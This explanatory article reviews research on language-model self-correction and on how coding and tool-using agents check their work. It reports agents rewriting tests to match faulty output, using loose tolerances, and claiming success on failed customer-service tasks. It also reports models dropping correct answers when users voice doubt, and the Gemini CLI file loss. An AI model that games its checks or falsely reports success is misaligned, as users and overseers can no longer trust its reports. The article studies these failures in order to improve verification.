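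Whether a model can correct itself also depends on the kind of error. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, compared with 22% for a stronger DeepSeek model. Over three rounds, GPT-3.5's correction rate rose to 68%, while DeepSeek's levelled off at about 20% after the first round. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as setting up the problem wrongly, which rereading the arithmetic doesn't expose. Similarly, in the terminal study, the more accurate agents detected a smaller share of their own errors.

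### Errors a model sees only in other people's text

A model sometimes fails to correct an error that it can recognise. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. The model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but when its own reply contained that claim, it ended the reply without correcting it.

Tsui measures this with a "blind spot" score:

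blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own text / accuracy after the same error in the user's text)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when an error is its own rather than the user's. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own would score 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, which is more recent and more capable than most of them, still scored 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, so the models already had the ability to correct themselves. The likely cause of the blind spot is training data. Words such as "wait" and "however" are almost absent from ordinary training conversations, whereas a typical example in two sets of text written by reasoning models contains 30 to 170 of them.

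The planted errors make the problem look easier to fix than it is. When Tsui showed models real errors they had made and missed, but presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models might lack the knowledge to recognise the rest, whoever made them.

### Right answers under pressure

A review can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, asked ten models questions from seven classification tasks and then challenged every answer, right or wrong. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 points on average. It fell by 7 points when the challenge was "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and by 23 when it was "I don't think so, are you sure?" Neither challenge gives an argument about the question, so the models seem to have been reacting to the user's doubt.

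All ten models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones. GPT-4, for example, changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. But 88.4% of its answers were right at first, so changing right answers lowered its accuracy by 0.884 × 0.104, or about 9 points. Even if every change to a wrong answer had produced the right one, those changes would have added back only 0.116 × 0.303, or 3.5 points. The measured net loss was 6.4 points. These models are from 2023, but the arithmetic applies to any model that is usually right and changes its answers too easily when challenged.

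### When checking is easier than doing

For some problems, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. To check a finished Sudoku grid, you confirm that the original clues are unchanged and that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9. Filling in the grid may take a long search. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some trial and error, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 is right. In computer science, NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, however hard they may be to find.

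A model still has to carry out the check correctly, and in 2024 models often failed at this step. Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on four kinds of problem, with 100 examples of each. In graph colouring, the model colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match, and checking a solution only requires comparing the two ends of each connection. In Game of 24, it combines four numbers to make 24. Blocksworld requires planning how to restack blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with the names disguised.

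| Problems solved out of 100 | Single answer | GPT-4 critiques itself | Exact checker reports first error | 15 fresh attempts, exact checker picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

The self-critique loop failed on graph colouring because GPT-4 rejected 113 of the 118 correct colourings it saw, then replaced them with worse ones. In Game of 24, it sometimes calculated that an expression equals 24 and still marked it as wrong. Performance improved only in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected just 15% of correct plans. The last column shows that much of the benefit of an exact checker comes from stopping once an answer is correct. In two of the four domains, fresh attempts with no feedback did slightly better than attempts guided by the first error.

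A model working from memory may have no easier way to check a factual claim. If it has the wrong birthplace for a politician, asking again will probably bring up the same wrong birthplace. Kamoi and colleagues describe a partial exception, for questions such as "Name some politicians who were born in NY". The model can go through its list and ask where each person was born, which is easier than the original question. This should help when a wrong name slipped into the list, but not when the model's information about that person is wrong. An agent can have the same difficulty checking its actions. In the refund example, the number of the card that received the money is in the airline's database, so the agent can't find it by rereading its draft reply.

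Open-ended judgements are harder still to assess because the standard is vague. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) told models to revise their answers to avoid stereotypes and toxic language. The answers improved, with Mistral-7B's share of unbiased answers to questions about age rising from 59% to 87%. But the models didn't reliably recognise the better version of a text. When shown two of their own responses and asked which was less toxic, they were right less often than their revisions had reduced toxicity. The answers may have improved partly because the instruction to revise included the goal, which could also have been in the first prompt. Kamoi and colleagues make this objection to earlier studies of toxic language.

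### What newer models gain and lose

Results have since become more favourable, at least on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five more recent models with no outside feedback. In SAT, one of the tests, the model has to assign true or false to variables so that every clause of a logical formula holds, and it can check a solution clause by clause. The other tests included BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), a set of expert-level questions.

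| Accuracy before → after (%) | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BBEH, open answers | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
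| HLE, multiple choice | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

Revision produced large gains on SAT problems. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed about three quarters of its wrong answers without spoiling any right ones. Within BBEH, gains were also larger on the subtasks that language-model judges rated as easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65). Revision tended to have no effect or make answers worse on subtasks such as movie recommendation, where there is little to verify or reason through.

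The HLE gains are less impressive than they look. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 11% of the questions right at first, but only 2.5% of all questions were right both before and after revision. It changed more than three quarters of its right answers to wrong ones and gained slightly more right answers on other questions. Two unrelated sets of guesses would produce a similar result. When a model has so few right answers to lose, its score can rise even if it can't tell which of its answers are wrong.

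In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, the same model replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved a little. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a majority vote, so their results don't show whether revision was the best use of the extra calls.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, often check themselves along the way. Wan and colleagues found that prompting two of them, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, to revise their answers lowered their average accuracy on five sets of puzzles and competition problems. With Self-Refine's prompts, o3-mini's accuracy fell from 73% to 70% and DeepSeek-R1's from 69% to 61%. With Reflexion's prompts, the figures were 72% and 55%. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found only marginal gains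 from adding correction methods to models that already have them built in.

Individual results varied around the averages. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, DeepSeek-R1 used Self-Refine to correct six wrong answers but changed four right answers to wrong ones. On Game of 24, it corrected its answers to 5% of the puzzles and spoiled right answers to 38%, so its accuracy fell from 85% to 52%. Game of 24 answers are very easy to check, so ease of checking can't be the only factor. High initial accuracy doesn't fully explain the loss either, since Gemini Pro started with even higher accuracy on SAT and didn't spoil any right answers.

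The prompt may be one reason that revision can make a model's answers worse. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* compared five revision prompts on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, using 11 models and the same first answers each time. All five prompts lowered accuracy on average. The neutral prompt lowered it the least, and more forceful instructions to switch answers introduced more errors than they corrected.

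Wan and colleagues got better results by having the model restate the task and list its variables and constraints before trying again, without criticising the old answer. This raised the average score by 5 points for o3-mini and 3 for DeepSeek-R1. A model could also write such a restatement before its first answer, in which case the gain would come from better prompting rather than self-correction.

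### When revision pays

Revision improves accuracy only if it fixes more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. If an agent always reports success, every wrong answer is also a false report, so revision reduces false reports only under the same condition.

With a for initial accuracy, and r and h for the shares of wrong answers fixed and right answers spoiled, as before, the condition is (1 − a)r > ah, or

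r / h > a / (1 − a).

The right-hand side rises steeply with initial accuracy. As Reitich points out, the fix rate has to be more than 3 times the spoil rate at 75% initial accuracy, and more than 19 times at 95%. If a model that is 95% accurate spoils more than about 5% of its right answers, revision will lower its accuracy even if it fixes every error.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* gives the counts needed to apply this to real runs:

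| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 230 of 1,319 (17%) | 2,921 of 3,270 (89%) | 1,049 of 1,319 (80%) |
| Wrong answers fixed | 381 (35.0%) | 122 (35.0%) | 130 (48.1%) |
| Right answers spoiled | 44 (19.1%) | 159 (5.4%) | 44 (4.2%) |
| r / h achieved | 1.8 | 6.4 | 11.5 |
| r / h needed | 0.2 | 8.4 | 3.9 |
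| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points | +6.5 points |

The two Llama models fixed the same proportion of their errors. The smaller one changed a much larger share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it still gained 25 points because it started with so few right answers. Its starting accuracy is surprisingly low for school arithmetic, and if a poor first prompt lowered it, this is the kind of gain that Huang and colleagues warned about. The larger model spoiled a smaller share of its right answers, but it had more of them to lose and its accuracy fell. Across all 82 model-task combinations in the study, revision lowered accuracy in 39, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ.

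Even accurate information about errors doesn't remove this effect. On the object-tracking puzzles, Tyen and colleagues calculate that correction with the true error location would raise one model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower another's from 99% to 92.8%.

Repeating the loop brings accuracy closer to a limit. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) gives the accuracy after each round as the right answers kept plus the wrong answers fixed. With the symbols used here,

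new accuracy = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r.

If r and h stay the same from round to round, as they nearly did for the Llama model in that paper, accuracy stops changing when it reaches r / (r + h). For r = 0.20 and h = 0.05, that is 80%. A model that starts at 30% rises toward that level, reaching 42.5%, then about 52%, then 59%, while one that starts at 95% falls toward it, reaching 91% and then 88%. In practice, the rates may also be close to zero. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that in multiple-choice tasks, both right and wrong answers mostly stayed the same, and extra rounds brought no steady gain.

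One way around the condition is to revise only the answers that seem likely to benefit. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* tested this with a small classifier that selects which answers to revise, using signals from the first answer such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer cut accuracy from 81% to 72%, while revising only the selected answers raised it to 86%. The classifier can also select too few answers. On a set of causal reasoning questions, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B's accuracy from 56% to 84%, but with the classifier it stayed at 56%.

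## Running tests, including tests the agent wrote

Running a program gives an agent a fact it can't get by rereading its answer. If it calls its new function and gets back 30, the function does return 30 for that input, whatever the agent believed about the code.

A test also needs an expected value, and running the program doesn't supply one. Suppose an online shop asks an agent to change its price calculation so that orders of ten or more items get 10% off. The agent mistakenly writes "more than ten" in the code. Ten mugs at $3 each should now cost $27, but the function returns $30. A test with an expected value of $27 fails and exposes the error. If the agent instead runs the function and copies the $30 result into the test as the expected value, the test will pass for as long as the bug is there.

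### Five kinds of test and their oracles

The table shows how five kinds of test would treat the faulty discount.

| Kind of test | Example | Oracle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing project test | Two mugs cost $6 | The developers who wrote it before the change | Passes, because it has no order of ten |
| Agent-written test | Ten mugs cost $27 | The agent's understanding of the request | Fails, if the agent worked out $27 from the request |
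| End-to-end test | A script puts ten mugs in a basket, pays, and reads the confirmation page | The request, as the script's author understood it | Fails if the script compares the total with $27, passes if it only looks for the page |
| Property test | For thousands of random orders, the total is never negative and never above full price | A general rule | Passes, because $30 is the full price |
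| Differential test | Past orders go through the old and new code, and any unapproved difference counts as an error | The old system | Passes for orders of ten, because the old code also charged $30 |

Existing tests can't repeat the agent's mistake, because somebody wrote them before the agent started. But they mostly check that old behaviour still works, and even tests written for a particular fix can be too weak. *SWE-ABS* (2026) applied stricter tests to AI-generated solutions on a popular coding leaderboard and found that one in five was wrong but had passed the original tests.

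*How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) recommends the last three kinds of test in the table. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and Anthropic's Claude models write and review about 90% of the team's code. The article describes Anthropic's own practice and doesn't measure how many errors each kind of test catches.

If a team can invest in only one kind of test, Osmani would choose end-to-end tests, which follow a whole user task such as buying something. An agent's code can pass tests of individual functions and still break the feature. End-to-end failures are also easier to diagnose. In Osmani's example, a small test reports only a timeout after 30 seconds, while the end-to-end test shows that the "Place order" button stayed disabled because the payment form never loaded. However, end-to-end tests are slower and more often flaky, meaning they sometimes fail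 when the code is fine. Osmani warns that an agent can learn from flaky tests to rerun failures when it should be fixing the code.

For a property test, the author writes a rule and a testing library generates thousands of inputs that might break it. One common rule is that encoding and then decoding data gives back the original. Another is that running a data migration twice has the same effect as running it once. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that infers such rules for existing software. The agent found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three widely used Python packages, and the developers have fixed several of the bugs. When an inferred rule fails, the rule itself may be wrong, rather than the software. The researchers did extensive manual validation, which an agent working alone wouldn't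 have.

Differential tests suit migrations, where the new system should behave like the old one. The old system's output serves as the expected value for each input, so nobody has to write expected values by hand. But the tests also treat the old system's bugs as correct, and they can't check features the old system never had. Osmani advises using random inputs or a sample of real traffic, ignoring irrelevant differences such as spacing, and keeping a list of approved changes.

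### What agents do when the choice is theirs

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, examined how six models tested their work on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a command line and a prompt that recommends testing edge cases, but otherwise lets the model decide how to work. The researchers then reran all the tasks on four of the models with changed prompts. These required two models that had written no new test file for many tasks to write at least one per task, and told two that had nearly always written test files not to write any.

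| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Tasks solved | Changed instruction | Tasks solved after the change | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 372 | None | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 371 | Write a test file | 366 | −3.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 359 | Write a test file | 359 | +9.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 317 | Write no test files | 304 | −49.0% |
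| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 305 | None | | |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 300 | None allowed | 291 | −32.9% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file, yet it solved nearly as many tasks as the leading models. With the new prompt, it wrote one in almost every task, but the number of tasks it solved didn't change. It solved 27 tasks that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had previously solved.

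None of the four differences in solved tasks is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the tests were useless. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, and some of the original runs used a different version of the harness. The experiment also doesn't compare testing with no testing, because the agents that had to stop writing test files could still run the project's existing tests or quick checks on the command line.

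Chen and colleagues graded the code and not the closing messages, so their study also doesn't show whether tests make the final report more accurate. A failed test could lead an agent to admit that it hasn't solved a task, even if it never fixes the code. A weak test that passes could lead the agent to claim success when the code is still wrong.

The contents of the test files may help explain why they made so little difference. An assertion fails if a value doesn't meet a condition, while a print statement only displays the value. In the files from five of the models (GPT-5.2 wrote too few to include), Chen and colleagues counted 8,796 assertions and 44,196 print statements that displayed a value from the running program, about five for each assertion.

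Printing is a reasonable way to find out how unfamiliar code behaves. But when an agent uses it as a check, the agent has to make the comparison itself, and it sees the actual value before deciding what to expect. In the shop example, a printed total of 30 for ten mugs at $3 looks plausible. To write an assertion beforehand, the agent would have had to work out the discount.

### Whether the tests catch realistic faults

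Agents' tests look about as good as people's when judged only by their form. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai et al., 2026) compared 179,732 test files from agents' code contributions with 24,941 from human ones, although people may have edited some of the agents' files. About 85% of the agents' assertions checked something specific, compared with 88% of the human ones. The agents' files covered nearly twice the variety of edge cases, such as empty lists and zeros. They also contained more features that can make a test flaky (0.41 per file, compared with 0.30).

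These figures come mostly from analysing the tests' text without running them. An assertion that ten mugs cost exactly $30 would count as strong.

A more direct method is mutation testing, where researchers plant faults in correct code and see whether the tests fail. In *SWE-Mutation*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had seven models from 2025 write tests for real software bugs. A good set of tests should fail on the buggy code and pass on the corrected code. With mini-SWE-agent, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote such tests for 29.8% of the bugs, and the others did so for 8% to 21%. In the Claude Code harness, which has better tools for editing files, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 40.4%.

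Sun and colleagues then planted further faults in the corrected code. The models' tests caught 71% of the faults on average when simple rules generated them, but only 40% when an agent studied the project and wrote faults resembling the mistakes that models make.

The second figure is low partly because Sun and colleagues kept only faults that had already escaped several sets of model-written tests, so it doesn't estimate how many ordinary errors would escape. But it may overstate how well the tests detect faults, because tests that fail on all code, including correct code, would count as catching every planted fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5's tests caught 63.7% of the faults with mini-SWE-agent but met the basic standard for only 29.8% of the bugs, so many of the detections must have come from tests that did not meet it.

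### Asking for a better technique

If agents' usual tests are weak, telling them to use a stronger kind might help. Dan Luu, a programmer who writes about software quality, tried this in 2026 with 26 prompts. The task was to write a program for Zstd, a data compression format, and hidden tests checked whether it was correct. One prompt gave no testing advice, and the rest each named a technique or tool, such as property-based testing, or gave some other short instruction. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the task 160 times with each prompt, half of them at a higher effort setting.

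No technique did much better than the rest, and the prompt without advice scored well above average. Luu cautions against reading much into the exact ranking. The more useful finding is what the agents did with the techniques:

- Told to use differential testing, none of the agents wrote two full implementations to compare. Where they did write something twice, they tended to put the same bug in both versions.
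- Told to use QuickCheck, a property-testing library, they checked a single property in 63 of 160 runs. Their random inputs were mostly invalid data, which the program rejected before reaching the difficult parts.
- Told to write tests first, they wrote about twice as many tests but did worse than average. In one difficult part of the format, which splits data into four streams, they tended to make all four streams identical.

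A test can miss a bug if its input is poorly chosen. Zstd requires a program to reverse the order of some bits between writing and reading, and agents often forgot to do this. Some of them tested this step with a palindrome. A palindrome such as 0110 is the same when reversed, so the test passes whether or not the program reverses it. The input 0010 would have exposed the bug, because its reverse is 0100.

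The agents were fairly good at identifying the risky parts. Luu wrote short instructions asking them to list likely mistakes in advance and choose inputs for which the right and wrong versions give different results. The instructions had the highest score but didn't fix the bit-order problem. In one run, the agent named the bit order as a risk, worked out the rule separately, reviewed its code, and then tested it with a palindrome, which is the same in either bit order.

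Agents generated inputs with a valid structure in only 10 of the 160 runs that prompted them to use fuzzing (testing with random data), but the tests found real bugs in about half of those 10. Although these results come mainly from one model and one task, they suggest that naming a technique in the prompt isn't enough, and that an agent needs to know which inputs would expose a likely mistake.

### How wrong code passed its checks in an engineering study

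In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) looked in detail at how agents' checks fail in finite element analysis. Engineers use this method to calculate how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into many small pieces. A wrong program can run without errors and produce plausible numbers.

The study had 17 tasks, such as calculating how a thin plate bends or how a metal bar deforms permanently. Six models attempted each task five times in each of two harnesses. SimpleAgent lets the model do little more than run Python code and submit its answer. OpenHands is a general coding harness with a command line, file editing and a web browser. The researchers compared each submitted function with a reference version on a fixed set of inputs.

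The agents submitted code in 926 of the 1,020 runs, and 249 of those submissions (27%) were wrong. In all 249 cases, the agent had done some checking. Three language models labelled what was wrong with the checks, using definitions that the researchers had developed partly by reading failed runs. A case could have several labels. The three models' labels matched completely in 104 cases, and a fourth model decided the rest.

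| Flaw in the checking | Share of the 249 failures | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate coverage | 73.1% | The tests left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs |
| Generic consistency checks | 70.3% | The agent took general properties as proof that the numbers were right |
| Non-independent checks | 28.5% | The code and the expected values shared an error or an unchecked assumption |
| Tests altered to fit the output | 12.0% | The agent changed the test, or its reading of the result, and left the code alone |
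| Untested last-minute edits | 6.0% | The agent changed the code after testing and submitted the new version unchecked |
| Loose assertions | 4.4% | The test accepted values that were far from correct |

The first two flaws occurred together in 55% of the failures. For a task on vibrating solids, GPT-5.6 Sol tested its program only on a cube aligned with the coordinate axes. The tests passed, but the program failed on a distorted shape. GLM-5.2's program failed on the same kind of shape after GLM-5.2 checked general properties, such as whether a matrix was symmetric. Many incorrect programs also have those properties.

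The shares don't show how much each flaw raises the risk of a wrong result, because Hamdi and colleagues labelled only failed submissions. Agents whose code was correct may have written equally narrow tests. A comparison with the 677 correct submissions would show which flaws are more common when the code is wrong.

Loose assertions were the rarest flaw, but they are easy to miss because the test looks precise. Computers round numbers, so a numerical test usually accepts any value within some tolerance of the expected one:

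|actual − expected| ≤ tolerance

In one of its tests, GPT-5.6 Luna set a tolerance larger than the displacement it was supposed to check. If the correct displacement were 0.4 mm and the tolerance 1 mm, a program that always returned zero would pass, because it would be off by only 0.4 mm. A program that returned 0.4 mm in the wrong direction, or three times the correct value, would be off by 0.8 mm and also pass. Luna's program passed Luna's own tests but then failed all six of the researchers' checks.

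A tolerance of 1% of the expected value would be 0.004 mm here, and all three wrong answers would fail. This kind of tolerance doesn't work when the expected value is zero, because it allows no rounding error. Those cases need a fixed tolerance that is small compared with the displacements elsewhere in the structure.

### Writing code and writing tests

Hamdi and colleagues also measured coding and test writing separately, with 15 models that had to answer in a single response without running anything. The model that scored highest on code did not score highest on tests. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.1% on code and 49.9% on tests, while GPT-6 Astra scored 82.4% and 82.6%. GPT-5.6 Luna was among the weaker models on code, at 54.1%, but came third on tests, at 74.3%.

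The two scores measure different things, so Astra's nearly equal figures don't mean it is equally good at both. A function counts as correct only if it matches the reference on every input, so one that is right on four inputs out of five earns nothing. The test score is the share of individual tests that accept the reference program and reject all the faulty programs assigned to them, so four good tests out of five earn 80%.

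The ability to write good tests was only loosely connected to the ability to write correct code. On five of the 17 tasks, none of Fable's tests met the standard, yet its code was correct in every attempt on four of those five. On the task about formulas for one triangular plate element, all of Fable's and Astra's tests met the standard, but Fable's code was correct in only two of five attempts and Astra's in none.

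A model with a high test score might still miss its own errors. The prompts described the behaviour that each test should cover, but an agent checking its own work has to decide this itself, and inadequate coverage was the most common flaw in the failed runs. The tests were also run on planted faulty programs rather than the model's own mistakes. The difference between the two rankings does suggest pairing a good coder with a good tester. Hamdi and colleagues tried this, as described in a later section.

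### Changing the test to fit the output

When a test fails, either the code or the test may be wrong. Luu found that when an agent's program was wrong, the agent had often either not tested an important behaviour or written a wrong expected result into the test. So it can be right to correct a test, if the agent has a reason that doesn't depend on what the code returned. In the shop example, the agent could reread the request, see "ten or more", and confirm that $27 is right. If it changes the expected value to $30 because the function returns $30, the test no longer checks whether the code does what the request asked for.

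Kimi K3 did the equivalent on a task about metal that has been stretched beyond its elastic limit. Its test contained the correct stress, but its program returned a different value. The agent replaced the correct number in the test with a calculation that reproduced the program's output. The revised test passed, but the unchanged program failed three of the researchers' five checks. The agent had evidence of the error and discarded it, which is arguably worse than never testing, because the record now includes a passing test.

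Hamdi and colleagues found 30 such cases. Ten were among Kimi K3's 37 failures, compared with one among Claude Opus 5's 19 and none among GPT-5.6 Sol's 26. The numbers are too small to rank the models with confidence, and they don't show intent.

The usual precaution is not to let the agent choose the test. A course page from Anthropic recommends saving a test that fails because of the bug before asking Claude to make it pass, with a rule in the harness that blocks edits to test files. A pass shows only that the code now gives the expected result for the test's inputs, so the page's description of a pass as proof that the bug is gone is too strong. An agent could get a pass by handling those inputs as a special case, and a test whose input is a palindrome would pass even if the code reversed the bit order.

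Blocking edits to tests also prevents the agent from fixing a wrong test. If the saved test wrongly gives $30 as the price of ten mugs, the agent can pass it only by breaking the discount. The agent therefore needs a way to report a test it thinks is wrong, so that someone else can decide whether to change it.

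## Reading back the final state

Many agent tasks change records instead of producing code, such as moving a booking, paying an invoice or reorganising a folder, and usually no one has written a test for the result. The agent can often still check its work with little effort by reading the record back, because most systems that let an agent change a record also let it view the record.

### Comparing before and after

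Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to send order 5120 to a new address on Hill Road. The order ships in three parcels. A full read-back has four steps:

1. Before changing anything, the agent reads the order and saves what it finds.
2. It makes the change.
3. It reads the order again by a route that doesn't rely on the tool's reply.
4. It compares the difference between the two readings with the change the customer requested.

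| Record | Before | Requested | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel 1 | Elm Street | Hill Road | Hill Road |
| Parcel 2 | Elm Street | Hill Road | Hill Road |
| Parcel 3 | Elm Street | Hill Road | Elm Street |
| Billing address | Elm Street | No change | Hill Road |

The tool may have correctly returned "order updated", but the comparison shows that one parcel is still going to the old address and that the billing address has changed for no reason. An agent that only opened the order and looked for "Hill Road" would have found it and stopped, missing both errors.

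Without a reading from before it started, the agent couldn't tell that the billing address used to be different. It could also take credit for a result that was already in place. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), which tests agents on business software, checks each platform before and after the run so that a task can't pass if the agent does nothing.

The route matters in the third step because different views of a system show different things. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking agents that operate computers, separates three views. The record of the run shows what the agent attempted, the screen shows what the app currently displays, and the saved files and databases show what will persist. For example, an edited note can appear on the screen before it is saved. VeriCUA treats the agent's closing message as a claim to investigate and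 never accepts it alone as proof that a requirement has been met.

The agent also has to read the right object. An agent asked to correct a budget spreadsheet could save a corrected copy elsewhere and then check the copy. The final check in *StateAct* (2026) guards against this by looking for the file or database the task names and rejecting evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created.

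### What a success message covers

A tool's reply and its effect are separate events, and either can happen without the other. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe a tool call by the action, the response r, the state before it S and the state after it S′. They call a tool atomic if r always matches the change from S to S′, so that every action either visibly succeeds or visibly fails. Many real tools aren't atomic, and the study lists four ways they go wrong:

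- **Timeout after dispatch:** the server receives the request and may carry it out, but the reply doesn't arrive in time.
- **Delayed visibility:** the change goes through, but the next reading comes from a copy of the data that hasn't caught up yet.
- **Partial success:** the tool completes some of the steps and may still return a success code.
- **Stale conflict:** somebody else has changed the record since the agent last looked, so the action fails.

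An agent can mistake a success for a failure after a timeout or a delay, and a failure for a success when an action only partly succeeds.

A success message may also count attempts as successes. Leth (2026), in *The model will tell you it worked when it didn’t*, gives two examples from a developer's own website. One feature notified search engines about changed pages and reported how many it had tried to submit as the number submitted, although the search service was rejecting all of them. Another cleared cached pages, which are stored copies that a site serves to save time. It reported success even for page names that didn't exist, because it issued the instruction without checking whether anything had happened. Leth found three features with this defect in one quarter, all already in use.

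A cache can make a read-back misleading. If an agent changes a price and reloads the page, it may see the old price and conclude that the edit failed. Or it may see the new price in its own session while customers still get the cached page with the old one. The agent should read the underlying record to check that the new price was saved, and it has to request the public page as a customer would to check that customers can see it.

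### Waiting before trying again

Because a change can take time to appear, an early read-back that finds nothing doesn't prove failure. The checks that Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues propose can therefore return true, false or unknown. Each one tests a postcondition, which is a statement that must hold after the action. For an invoice, it is

row exists AND invoice number is correct AND amount is correct.

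A check that only confirmed that the invoice's database row existed would accept a half-written invoice. Someone also has to write the postcondition (what must be true afterward) for each kind of action, since the tool call alone doesn't determine it.

When a reply is ambiguous, the wrapper (a layer of software around the tool) waits and then reads the state. If the change is there, the wrapper stops. If the result is still unknown, it waits longer and repeats the action only after confirming that the change is absent. Retrying sooner could charge a customer twice if the first payment succeeded but the reply was lost. The retry also carries an idempotency key, a label shared by all attempts at the same operation, which lets the server discard duplicates if it supports such keys.

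In 300 simulated runs with injected faults, the wrapper significantly reduced duplicate actions, while the rate of completed tasks stayed about the same. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the prompt for the other agents told them to retry failed calls without checking. The published algorithm also misses some errors because it reads the state only after an ambiguous reply. It doesn't check after a plain success code, so the wrapper would accept the order with one parcel still going to Elm Street.

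### The Gemini CLI file loss

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta lost files while trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) summarises Gupta's analysis. Gupta had asked the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. The agent's command to create a folder failed, but the agent continued as though it had worked.

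The agent then moved the files one at a time. According to Gupta, the Windows move command renames a file when the destination doesn't exist, so each file got the same name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last was left. The agent discovered the loss when Gupta couldn't find the new folder and asked it to undo the changes. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* links to Gupta's bug report and session log. The account comes from Gupta and is therefore presented in the database as an allegation.

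Gupta traced the failure to the agent never reading back the result of the command that should have created the folder. A read-back at the end of the run would have found the damage too late. When a step can destroy data, the agent needs to check what that step depends on before taking it.

### How often agents report changes that didn't happen

Advani looked for false successes in 9,876 customer-service runs from tau2-bench and 1,879 runs from AppWorld. The tau2-bench runs came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the agent failed the task in 1,730 of them. Advani then searched the closing messages of the failed runs for phrases that indicated a false success, such as "has been processed", and phrases that indicated an honest failure, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". Advani counted messages with both or neither as ambiguous.

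| | Airline | Retail | Telecom | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,797 | 4,029 | 4,050 | 9,876 |
| Failures | 393 | 895 | 442 | 1,730 |
| False success, share of failures | 45% | 47–48% | 3% | 36% |
| Honest failure, share of failures | 38% | 28% | 79% | 44% |
| Ambiguous, share of failures | 17% | 24% | 18% | 21% |
| False success, share of all runs | 10% | 10–11% | 0.4% | 6% |

Advani's percentages are shares of failures, and the last row converts them to shares of all runs. A customer who has just read a confident closing message would want to know how often a claim of success is false. If all 8,146 successful runs ended with such a claim, the 616 false successes make up about 7% of all success claims.

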